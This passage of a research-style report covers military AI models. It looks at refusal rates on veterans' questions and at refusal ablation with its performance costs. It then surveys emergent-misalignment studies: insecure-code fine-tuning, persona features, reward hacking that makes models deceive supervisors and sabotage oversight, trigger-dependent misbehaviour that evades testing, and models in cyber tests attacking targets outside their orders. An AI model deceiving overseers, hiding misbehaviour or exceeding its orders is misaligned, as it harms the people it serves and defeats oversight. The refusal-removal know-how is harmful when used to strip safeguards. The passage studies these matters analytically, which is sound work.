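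The experts also objected to the question, which assumed a type of weapon and gave almost no information about the building. A competent human would have asked what the building was, where it was and why the user wanted that weapon. A refusal and a list of bombs both leave out these questions. Training a model to stop refusing doesn't teach it to challenge a bad question, and might make it less likely to do so.

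Scale replied that the image was meant only to show that a customized model can respond to military questions. Its spokesperson, Heather Horniak, called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical website example as the output of a deployed model. The company then added the caption "for demo purposes only". The reply is partly fair, because when Tadross put a similar question to the real model, its answer included factors such as the hardness of the target and the distance to civilian facilities, which is closer to what the experts wanted. But Scale itself chose the example to advertise a product it described as accurate.

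By 2026 Defense Llama had become a minor part of Scale's business. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* offers "custom LLMs for defense", still based on Llama 3, which the company says it tests on its own Pentagon-specific benchmarks. Scale AI's *Donovan* mentions Defense Llama as one existing model customers could use, but also lets them pick their preferred provider. Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* makes the broader claim that the company can turn "any AI model" into reliable tools. A fine-tuned Llama from 2024 is presumably hard to sell to customers who can now use much newer models. Emil Michael didn't mention Llama in his September 2026 remarks about Claude's replacements on Maven, as reported by Vincent.

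The Pentagon raised Scale AI's contract for sifting data and supporting decisions from $100 million to $500 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, as Gokmen (2026) reports in *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*. Neither article connects the contract to Defense Llama, and it isn't public whether any unit still uses the model.

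### EdgeRunner, Nvidia and Reflection

EdgeRunner AI builds models that run on a soldier's own device, for customers who may have no connection to a data center or whose connection an enemy may be jamming. In July 2025 the company released a free test version to anyone with a Pentagon email address, according to Military Embedded Systems' *AI assistant for warfighters is now in beta for military users* (2025). The model had 24 billion parameters and came with add-ons for jobs such as logistics and combat medicine. The US Navy later cleared the company's platform for data up to the secret level, according to Spider's Web's *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem* (2026).

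The company adapts other developers' open-weight models. EdgeRunner 20B is based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and EdgeRunner Medium is based on Mistral Small 3.2. The company's paper *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) claims that this small model matches GPT-5, then one of the best models in the world, on a range of military tasks.

EdgeRunner AI developed a more recent model, EdgeRunner-Camo, with the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, using data from CamoGPT, the center's own system. The company's announcement, *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*, reports that the model reduced error rates by up to 37% on six new Army benchmarks, but includes no refusal rate.

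The Pentagon has also made deals directly with makers of open models. Nvidia and Reflection AI were among the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements for classified networks. Nvidia's deal centers on its Nemotron models, which customers can inspect and modify, according to TechSpot. Reflection, a startup founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not yet released a model when it signed. Its spokeswoman called the deal a "shared understanding" and a first step.

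The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave it an obvious reason to want models it can keep and modify without asking the developer. American officials also want domestic alternatives to the open models that Chinese companies distribute worldwide. There is no public evidence that either deal includes a version that refuses less. But if the Pentagon wants Nemotron to answer questions about violence, someone will probably have to change it, because two small Nemotron models answered only 35.3% and 24.7% of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner AI's test.

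### The case for fewer refusals

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that safety training often hinders military missions, because military action is inherently violent and soldiers may need answers quickly in dangerous places. They conclude that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question.

The argument for removing refusals is strongest where there is no network connection. A medic with one small model on a laptop and no signal has fewer options after a refusal than an analyst at a desk, who can try another model, search a database or ask a colleague. Vague replies can waste even more time than flat refusals, because the reader has to finish them before realizing that the model has avoided the question. Refusals could also do harm that no benchmark measures, if a frustrated officer stops using the model even for the jobs it does well.

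The Pentagon seems to find this persuasive, since it asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse, as *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports. Refusals are also not a very good barrier. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the commercial models tested by Vals AI identified targets when asked directly, and that almost all could be persuaded to. If so, refusals may hinder an honest soldier more than someone willing to lie.

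The claim that refusals lead to deaths is much less certain. There doesn't seem to be a public record of a soldier who came to harm because a chatbot refused, though it's easy to imagine a case. Bryant's view also weakens the argument for some uses, because if professionals wouldn't let a language model choose bombs, its refusal to choose one does them little harm. The argument is stronger for background questions, such as how an insurgent group operates, where a soldier can check the answer against other information. Wrong answers can also lead to deaths, so the quality of the answers gained by removing refusals matters as much as their number.

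### What the veterans' questions found

FitzGerald and colleagues tested the 31 public models and three of EdgeRunner AI's own models on the veterans' 221 questions. The veterans wrote the questions without AI assistance, and the main author was a Special Forces veteran of 20 years.

A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second language model, the judge, classified the reply. The researchers had first tried using the judge alone, but it marked many full answers as refusals because the violent content triggered its own safety training and made it misinterpret the task.

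The table gives results for some of the models. The remaining replies were mostly deflections or blanks.

| Model | Answered | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EdgeRunner 20B after refusal ablation | 69.5% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% |
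| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% |

The share of questions answered varied widely by developer. None of the six OpenAI models answered more than 12.5%, while the two Claude models answered 46.6% and 39.2%. A unit that switched from a public Claude model to the public GPT-5.2 would have lost most of its answers to questions like these. This might help explain why the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI in particular, although the models on its classified networks weren't the public ones tested. The best public model would be an awkward choice for an American military buyer because it came from a Chinese company, DeepSeek.

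Settings also affected how often a model answered. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions when it replied immediately and 16.6% when it reasoned first. Perhaps reasoning gave it more opportunity to classify a question as against policy, but the paper doesn't investigate this, and DeepSeek R1 is also a reasoning model.

EdgeRunner 20B did exactly as badly as its base model, refusing nearly everything the veterans asked, even though the company had trained it for military work and claimed that it matched GPT-5 at such work. Teaching a model about military subjects doesn't necessarily make it willing to discuss them. Scale's fine-tuning of Defense Llama, which did aim to reduce refusals, may have worked better, but outsiders can't compare the two without published figures.

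EdgeRunner Medium's result is more encouraging for a military buyer, because the model answered 63.7% without any refusal ablation. The published results don't include the unmodified Mistral model, so it's unclear how much of this came from EdgeRunner's training. The base model is the more likely explanation, since the company's training had no effect on gpt-oss-20b's refusals. A contractor might therefore avoid much of the problem by starting from a model that refuses less.

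### What refusal ablation costs

Refusal ablation weakens the internal pattern most closely associated with refusing. FitzGerald and colleagues produced many edited versions of EdgeRunner 20B, from barely changed to badly damaged, and tested each one for refusals and performance on other tasks. In the table below, each change is relative to the unedited model's score, so a 10% loss would lower a score of 80 to 72.

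| Veterans' questions answered | Military tasks, average | General tasks, average | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0% (unedited) | | | |
| 39.2% | −0.1% | −0.9% | −7.6% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |
| 82.7% (most heavily edited) | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% |

The first gains in answer rate barely reduce military performance, but later gains reduce it much more. The model goes from answering almost none of the questions to answering 39.2% with no clear loss on military tasks, and it reaches 69.5% with an average loss of 2%. Going from 69.5% to 93.1% lowers military performance by another 12 points. In the most heavily edited version, the answer rate falls back to 82.7%, and the model has lost about a third of its military performance.

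A rough calculation shows how common sensitive questions must be for each edit to increase the number of correct answers a soldier gets. It assumes that the unedited model never refuses routine questions, that the model is as accurate on sensitive questions like the veterans' as on routine ones when it answers, and that each edit reduces accuracy by the average military loss. The version that answers 69.5% of sensitive questions then gives more correct answers than the unedited model if at least 3 in 100 questions are sensitive. The 93.1% version gives more correct answers than the 69.5% version only if slightly more than half of the questions are sensitive. Few soldiers are likely to ask that many questions about violence and terrorism.

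This calculation favors the edited models because it treats a wrong answer as no worse than a refusal. FitzGerald and colleagues looked at questions that the original model answered correctly and a heavily edited one got wrong. The edited model reasoned at the same length as the original, but its reasoning "was simply wrong more often". A user can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but may be unable to tell that the model has become less accurate. If wrong answers do more harm than refusals, the share of sensitive questions would have to be higher for either edit to be worthwhile.

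The losses also varied widely by subject. The version that answers 93.1% of the veterans' questions lost 4% on a cybersecurity test but 24% on one about the C-130 transport aircraft and about 20% on one about ground maintenance. The researchers manually checked the failures and found no major pattern. A unit would therefore have to test an edited model on its own kind of work, since the model could have an acceptable average and still do much worse in the one subject the unit needed.

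The fall on TruthfulQA deserves more attention than the paper gives it. TruthfulQA is a public multiple-choice test based on popular misconceptions about subjects such as health, law and politics. At the 69.5% answer rate, the model's TruthfulQA score had already fallen by 13%, while its average score on general tasks had fallen by 2.3%. Scores on the other general tests barely changed or fell by a few percent, except for instruction following, which rose by 4.4% and pulled the average up. Even at the 39.2% answer rate, where performance on military tasks had barely fallen, the TruthfulQA score was down 7.6%.

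FitzGerald and colleagues don't explain why TruthfulQA scores fall so much. One guess is that a model uses some of the same internal processes to refuse a dangerous request and to reject a false claim, so weakening one weakens the other. A lower score doesn't mean that the edited model lies or has become misaligned, and the test doesn't measure emergent misalignment. But intelligence analysts have to distinguish what is true from what many people believe, so even the milder edit may not be worthwhile for them.

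Other models can lose more performance. The researchers also tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that someone else had edited. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8%, but its scores fell by an average of 12.3% on general tasks and by 27.8% on a set of very difficult science questions. The results for EdgeRunner 20B are therefore a poor guide to how the same kind of edit would affect another model, especially a much larger frontier model.

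### How far to trust the numbers

The veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, so the answer rates can't show how often soldiers get refusals in everyday work. FitzGerald and colleagues say the questions are also common, but give no figures for how often they come up. The Pentagon could find out fairly easily from the prompts users have entered on GenAI.mil, but it hasn't published a count of refusals.

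The test also set a low bar for an "answer". The program sent the judge model only replies that contained a typical refusal phrase and counted the rest as answers. Without such a phrase, a vague or evasive reply would have counted, as would a confident reply full of errors. The bomb recommendations on Scale's home page would have counted too. The researchers checked accuracy on separate military tests, so nobody knows how many of the newly answered sensitive questions the edited model got right.

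With 221 questions, the sampling error around a score of 66.7% is about six points in either direction. The test is too small to establish whether DeepSeek R1, EdgeRunner Medium or the edited EdgeRunner 20B answers the most questions, but it is large enough to distinguish any of them from GPT-5.2.

All 20 authors work for EdgeRunner AI, and the company has used the paper to promote its models. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents* cites the research on refusals and then calls for "military-specific AI built from the ground up". This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the paper's recommendations. Its measurements are more credible, partly because some of them are embarrassing for the company, including the finding that its own military model refused 96.7% of questions from veterans.

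Outsiders can't repeat the most important parts of the work. EdgeRunner AI keeps the veterans' questions and the military task tests private, citing national security, though US service members and civil servants can ask to audit the military task tests and the evaluation methods. The researchers are releasing a separate set of 1,047 questions written by a language model. Scores on it correlate reasonably well with scores on the veterans' set, but many of its questions use invented terms or have no answer. One is about the weaknesses of an aircraft carrier's electronic warfare equipment but doesn't name the carrier.

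The researchers had three different models judge the same replies, and each pair of judges agreed in at least 98.6% of cases. All three could still share the same mistakes, and the researchers have left a direct comparison with human judgments for later work.

### Training a model without the refusals

FitzGerald and colleagues regard refusal ablation as a stopgap. They say that raising answer rates into the high 90s lowers performance on core tasks by 10% to 30%, which they consider unacceptable. They propose building a military model from the ground up instead. The developer would do all of the post-training itself, and perhaps some of the earlier training, without examples that teach the model to refuse military questions. The model would then never learn those refusals, so the developer wouldn't have to damage it by removing them.

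This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. EdgeRunner Medium answered most of the questions without ablation, though it still refused a third of them. The proposal is also expensive, because a contractor that starts from an earlier stage of the model loses the post-training that Meta or OpenAI has already paid for. It has to reproduce that training, including the parts that make the model good at following instructions, and leave out only the refusals. Some open-weight families make this easier. Meta, for example, publishes Llama both as a pretrained model and as a version tuned for conversation.

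The researchers would still keep safety behaviors that don't interfere with a mission. They also used a model to find and remove requests for illegal activities from their synthetic questions. So they do recognize a limit, which is roughly what the law allows.

A developer would have trouble building that limit into a model. Whether a strike is lawful can depend on who is in the building and what the commander knows, and a question about how to carry it out may mention neither. Impersonating someone online could be harassment or an authorized intelligence operation. If the developer leaves out every example of refusing in such cases, the model may also help with unlawful requests. If the developer includes some, it must decide which requests resemble crimes closely enough to refuse, and the model will again sometimes refuse soldiers' legitimate requests.

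The paper also recommends keeping these models away from children and other vulnerable people, and protecting them with the best available security even when their training data is entirely unclassified. The security recommendation is hard to follow for a company whose products run on laptops in the field.

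## Whether training on harmful or offensive tasks makes a model misaligned

Changing a model to make it more useful in war might also change it in ways that nobody intended. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, imagine a defense ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less and accidentally gets one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. Their worry comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples led to bad behavior on unrelated subjects. As an argument about government variants, it needs four premises:

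1. Developers make government variants by training a finished model further.
2. Training on a narrow harmful task can make a model misbehave broadly.
3. Military training data resemble the tasks that have this effect.
4. The developer and the agency might not notice the change.

Several teams have made models broadly misaligned by training them on harmful tasks, though less reliably than the first results suggested. The argument that military training would have the same effect is weakest where it assumes that military data resembles those tasks.

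### Which variants involve further training

The argument doesn't apply to variants that keep the public model's weights, such as Mythos 5.1 or a model sold under more permissive usage terms. If one of these is misaligned, the public version is too.

The question applies to Defense Llama and EdgeRunner AI's models, which were trained further. Whether it applies to Claude Gov is less clear, because Anthropic may have fine-tuned a finished Claude, changed the original post-training, or only given the model different standing instructions. If OpenAI built its Mission Models, it probably trained them further too, since the draft clause mentions "refinement".

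### The insecure-code experiment

In February 2025, researchers released the experiment that started this line of work. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in *Nature*, describes the experiment and adds new results. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant replied with code that contained a security vulnerability. The requests didn't mention security, and the replies contained no comment or warning. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, as the researchers expected.

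The researchers didn't expect how the fine-tuned GPT-4o behaved outside its training task. They asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score each answer for harm and discard the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and almost zero for weaker models.

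The 20% figure is high partly because the researchers picked those eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behavior, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which would still be far too high for a model that reads intelligence reports. Betley and colleagues call the behavior diffuse and not directed at a goal, and they warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

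### The same code, openly requested

For one control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for code with vulnerabilities, for example to use in teaching. If harmful content were enough to cause broad misalignment, training on these examples should have caused it too. The model did not behave like the one trained on the ordinary requests.

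As another control, the researchers fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests that a public model would refuse. This training data was at least as bad as insecure code. The resulting models helped with harmful requests but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model, by contrast, usually still refused openly harmful requests, but it gave malicious answers to innocent ones.

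| Training examples | What the assistant does in them | Broad misalignment afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code, ordinary request | Gives the user flawed code without saying so | Yes: 20% of answers to the eight questions |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching | Gives the user the flawed code they asked for | Nothing similar |
| Answers to harmful requests | Gives the user the harmful help they asked for | Nothing similar |
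| Secure code, ordinary request | Gives the user working code | Nothing similar |

In both harmful controls, the user knowingly gets what they asked for. In the original data, the assistant deceives someone who wanted working code. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model generalizes more from the assistant's apparent intent during training than from the content of its replies. An assistant that secretly gives people broken code is probably malicious, and a malicious assistant would also give hostile answers about ruling the world. Writing broken code for a teacher who asked for it doesn't indicate what views an assistant has on that subject.

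A more mundane explanation is that GPT-4o would probably write insecure code for a class even without fine-tuning. If so, training it on such examples would change its behavior little, leaving little to generalize to other tasks. The controls may also have had small effects, since the article says only that they didn't lead to "similar" misbehavior and gives no rates for them in its main text. On either explanation, though, a developer that wants a model to do unpleasant things is better off training it on examples in which someone openly asks for them.

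### What changes inside the model

OpenAI's researchers looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which a person can interpret, and compared the features before and after training on bad advice. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, became more active after the training. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened it in the normal GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. When they weakened it in misaligned models, the misalignment fell.

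One proposed explanation is that a model learns many kinds of characters during pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning that rewards wrong advice strengthens a bad character, because such a character is more likely to give wrong advice. The same character also does other bad things, so the model starts doing those too. Some reasoning models referred to such a character in their written reasoning as a "bad boy persona".

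Most of the training data in this study consisted of wrong but nonviolent answers about subjects such as health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and correct answers on the same subjects caused none. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code, 75% of the examples had to be wrong.

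The persona explanation fits the controls well, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad effects as still contested. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied across questions, and that the original model's internal response to a question helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. This suggests that some of the weakness exists before fine-tuning.

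### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code for comparison, and did each run twice with different random seeds. They then gave the models 240 unfinished sentences to complete, rather than questions to answer. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

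Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code in both runs. Three others were significantly more misaligned in one run, and the other seven in neither. The two models affected in both runs each have more than 200 billion parameters, and across all 12, the effect tended to be greater in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). Models that were initially better aligned also tended to worsen more, although the researchers warn that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

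Training on bad medical advice lowered scores on the alignment test more reliably than training on insecure code, and did so in all 12 models. Some of the drop is a measurement problem, because the test has many items about harm and safety, and a model trained to be reckless with patients will do badly on those even if its recklessness hasn't generalized very far. Similarly, a military model that scores badly on items about violence may only be repeating its training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* criticizes existing tests for failing to separate this kind of repetition from behavior that has spread beyond the training tasks.

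*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that narrow training did produce misalignment, but that the results depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the data. It concludes that the phenomenon is "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied.

These results make the argument stronger for some government variants than for others. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic supply are presumably large and began as well-aligned public versions, like the models that insecure code affects most. EdgeRunner 20B doesn't fit that profile. Its base model, gpt-oss-20b, was one of the 12, and the insecure-code version of it scored better on alignment than the secure-code version. Other kinds of training data can still misalign small models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* cites work in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after narrow training.

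### Training a model to stop refusing

A contractor that wants fewer refusals might fine-tune a model on full answers to violent or sensitive questions. Betley and colleagues did almost the same thing in a control where they trained models to comply with harmful requests. The military version should be milder, if anything, since most of the questions are legitimate. The control is therefore fairly good evidence that such training doesn't cause emergent misalignment by itself, although people cite the experiment to show that the training is dangerous.

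OpenAI's results with helpful-only models are a reason for some caution. The researchers think helpful-only training probably caused GPT-4o's suicide suggestions, and further fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made them worse. They also used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice in two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini, and the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Betley and colleagues cite this as a general weakness of helpful-only models, but the difference didn't appear when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on fixed examples. A model that no longer refuses requests may behave well and still be more easily damaged by later mistakes in training.

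Refusal ablation is harder to judge because it edits the weights directly, without training examples from which a model could infer anyone's intent. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), the closest test, compared two open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen, with versions that someone else had ablated. Each model predicted week by week whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall, for a total of 21,600 decisions. None of the models refused, so any difference between a model and its ablated version was a side effect of the edit.

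The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words that express uncertainty when prompted to criticize their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and clearly rose in Qwen. None of the models picked stocks well.

This is a draft by one independent researcher, it covers edits by a single supplier, and only the rise in optimism confirmed a prediction made in advance. Optimism about stocks isn't misalignment, but if the same shift occurred in a military model, a planning officer who asked whether an operation would succeed would get a more optimistic answer with fewer words of doubt. A test that counts refusals would not detect this bias.

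Ablation can also make a model better at its job. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that graders flagged 12.3% of a model's summaries as sanitized before ablation and 3.7% after. The original model sometimes left out crucial details of the offense that the edited one kept. A court wouldn't want those omissions, so the original was less well aligned for that work, and the same would be true for an analyst summarizing reports of a massacre. But the edited model was also easier to misuse. It complied with 55.5% of genuinely harmful requests, up from 14.5% before ablation.

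FitzGerald and colleagues didn't test their ablated military model broadly for misalignment. Its TruthfulQA score fell, as did those of Betley and colleagues' misaligned insecure-code models, but a lower score doesn't necessarily indicate misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that truthfulness and alignment often get worse separately. Of 15 cases in which training damaged at least one of them, it damaged both in only five. In one run, gpt-oss-20b itself became less truthful without becoming misaligned.

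### Training on doctrine and intelligence documents

Field manuals and intelligence reports contain a lot of violence, but they are very different from the data that caused emergent misalignment, because they mostly contain accurate information that their readers want. The closest data in the experiments were the sets of correct advice, which caused no misalignment. Those sets covered subjects such as health and law, where wrong answers can do harm.

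Military deception is a harder case, because some doctrine teaches officers how to mislead an enemy. A model trained on it would learn to write false radio messages and plan fake troop movements. It would still be honest with the officer who asked, and only the enemy would be deceived. Many of the harmful requests in the compliance control presumably also had victims other than the user, so its result is mildly reassuring here. But the control didn't test thousands of examples that are all about lying, and somebody should do that before training a model on them.

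Training on wrong answers is probably more dangerous than training on violent ones. Suppose a contractor has a language model write thousands of military questions and answers, and a quarter of the answers contain mistakes that no expert has caught. These data would resemble the subtly wrong health advice much more than an accurate manual on ambushes would. A careful trainer would want to exclude examples like Scale AI's demonstration of how to choose a bomb, which experts found useless. Developers of military models therefore have a safety reason, as well as a practical one, to check their data for accuracy.

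In OpenAI's study, training on wrong answers written by people had weaker effects than training on synthetic ones. The human-written answers produced broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Old training material with ordinary human errors may therefore be safer than new material generated by a model.

### Training on offensive cyber work

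Offensive cyber training is the closest of the three to the insecure-code experiment, because both involve code that someone could use to break into a system. How the developer writes the examples would strongly affect whether the training makes the model misaligned.

If an operator asks for a way into a particular server in each example and the assistant supplies one, the training resembles the control in which a teacher asked for insecure code. But a cyber unit might also want a model that can hide a flaw in software an enemy will install. The simplest training examples for this would pair ordinary coding requests with subtly sabotaged replies, which would repeat the original experiment almost exactly. The developer could avoid this by having the operator ask for the sabotage in every example. The assistant would then learn the same skill while doing what the operator asked.

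Reinforcement learning adds a separate risk. If a developer trains a model by letting it attack practice systems and having a program score the results, the model might learn to cheat the scoring program, known as reward hacking, because that is easier than doing the task. OpenAI's researchers found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, although they scored 0% on the main misalignment test. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, covers the same problem, and its title suggests a broader effect. Even if it never talked about enslaving humans, a model with a habit of deceiving its supervisors would be a serious problem for a cyber unit.

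Training on purely defensive tasks looks less worrying. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) found that small models trained on authorized defensive tasks became much better at them and complied with only slightly more harmful requests. Isaac and Gervais didn't test the models' wider alignment.

It isn't public whether any developer has trained a government variant to write exploits. Developers may not need to, because public frontier models already contain a great deal of information about software vulnerabilities.

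| Type of change | Closest experiment | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning to stop refusing | Models trained to comply with harmful requests | Easier to misuse; broad misalignment unlikely |
| Refusal ablation | Fafuła's stock predictions | Some change in judgment; effect on alignment unknown |
| Accurate doctrine and intelligence documents | Correct advice on health, law and other subjects | Little reason to expect misalignment |
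| Inaccurate military answers | Subtly wrong advice | A real risk, depending on the share of errors |
| Exploit writing, openly requested | Insecure code requested for teaching | Probably safe; not tested directly |
| Sabotaged code for unsuspecting users | The original insecure-code experiment | A serious risk, especially for large models |

### Whether anyone would notice

The ordinary form of emergent misalignment is easy to detect. If a model gives misaligned answers 6% of the time, asking it 50 suitable questions has about a 95% chance of producing at least one such answer, assuming the answers are independent. The misaligned answers in these experiments, such as praise for Nazis, were also crude enough for anyone to spot, so a developer's usual alignment tests would very likely catch a model that gave them.

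If a model misbehaves in only 1 of every 1,000 answers, however, the same 50 questions would miss it 95% of the time. Given the unevenness that Zhang and colleagues found, a short questionnaire could also happen to avoid the subjects on which a model goes wrong.

Testing for refusals wouldn't reveal the misalignment. A buyer could have found that the insecure-code model refused about as often as a public model, and concluded that nothing else had changed.

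A bigger problem is misbehavior that appears only in certain circumstances. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. They also found that models trained to write insecure code misbehaved more when asked to answer in the form of code, including some that had seemed fine in ordinary conversation. A cyber model could therefore pass a test made of chat questions and still misbehave when used for cyber tasks. For a government variant, the trigger could be a secrecy marking or the standing instructions on a classified network. The developer might never test the model with either, and may be unable to see how it behaves after delivery.

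The agency can see how the model behaves in use but doesn't necessarily know what the developer trained it on. Even if it did, reading the data might not reveal a problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any number with bad associations, such as 666, and found that another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. A contractor that uses one model to write training data for another could in principle pass on a problem that nobody would find by reading the data.

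Developers can also check for misalignment by examining a model's internal activity. In OpenAI's study, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment test still found nothing. The feature was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. Increased activity in this feature is probably the best available warning sign, but measuring it requires access to the weights and a tool built for that particular model. OpenAI could do this for the military versions of its own models, but an agency that buys a closed model can't and has to trust that the developer has checked.

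### Honest framing and other remedies

Defenders of military models can reasonably reply that the armed forces don't need to hide what they want from a model. An officer can openly ask for a plan to destroy a bridge, under lawful authority, and the training examples can include that context. If models generalize from the apparent intent in their training examples, then training on open requests from legitimate users for violent or destructive help should be about as harmless as the teaching control.

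A technique called inoculation prompting supports this reply. The developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behavior to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. In the training examples, cheating on a test, for instance, becomes something the user has permitted. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Tan and colleagues used this method to reduce emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

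But the bad behavior doesn't entirely go away, and Tan and colleagues could bring much of it back with the right prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another study of the technique, in which two of six models became more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to. It also summarizes tests of three remedies that developers use. All three reduced misalignment, but some of what remained appeared only in response to triggers, including harmless prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can hide misalignment in this way.

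For a military model, the hidden trigger could be a mention of authorization. A model that has learned to write exploits whenever a message mentions lawful authority will presumably also write them for an insider who falsely claims to have it. Framing the training tasks honestly might keep the model's aims intact but leave it very easy to misuse.

Developers can also reduce misalignment without changing how the task is framed. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o during training, but making smaller adjustments at each training step removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

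Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early is a reliable fix. They found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's coding skill kept improving after the misalignment had begun, so stopping early would have reduced its performance somewhat. The disagreement may come from the different models and tests, or from how much lost skill each team would accept. Early stopping also never worked that well for medical advice, where the bad behavior appeared long before the models had finished learning the task. Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B still misbehaved under hostile prompts about as much as the fully trained one.

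Mixing ordinary data into the training set may be more practical for a contractor. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five defenses, including inoculation prompting. The defense that worked best overall was mixing in general examples chosen because an aligned model and a misaligned model would predict them with different accuracy.

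A developer can also try to repair the model afterwards. OpenAI's researchers trained their misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. It's unclear how far to trust such quick repairs. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a similar recovery depended largely on the length of the good answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again switch between aligned and misaligned.

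None of these experiments trained a frontier model on real military data, and most used a few thousand short examples, whereas a government variant might be trained for months on long autonomous tasks. Some of these gaps would take little work to fill. EdgeRunner AI already has the same military model before and after refusal ablation, and could give both versions the 240 sentences that Schreiber and Goldstein used. A laboratory could also train two copies of a large open-weight model to write exploits, one with openly authorized requests and one without, and compare their answers to innocent questions in both chat and code.

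## How models behave in cyber tests and war games when safeguards are off

The experiments on emergent misalignment mostly measured models' short written answers. An agency that gives a model tools and a long task also needs to know what the model will do over many hours, and whether it will stay within its orders. The best public evidence comes from cybersecurity tests, because testers routinely switch off a model's classifiers to find out how well it can attack. In several such tests in 2026, models attacked companies and people that nobody had told them to attack.

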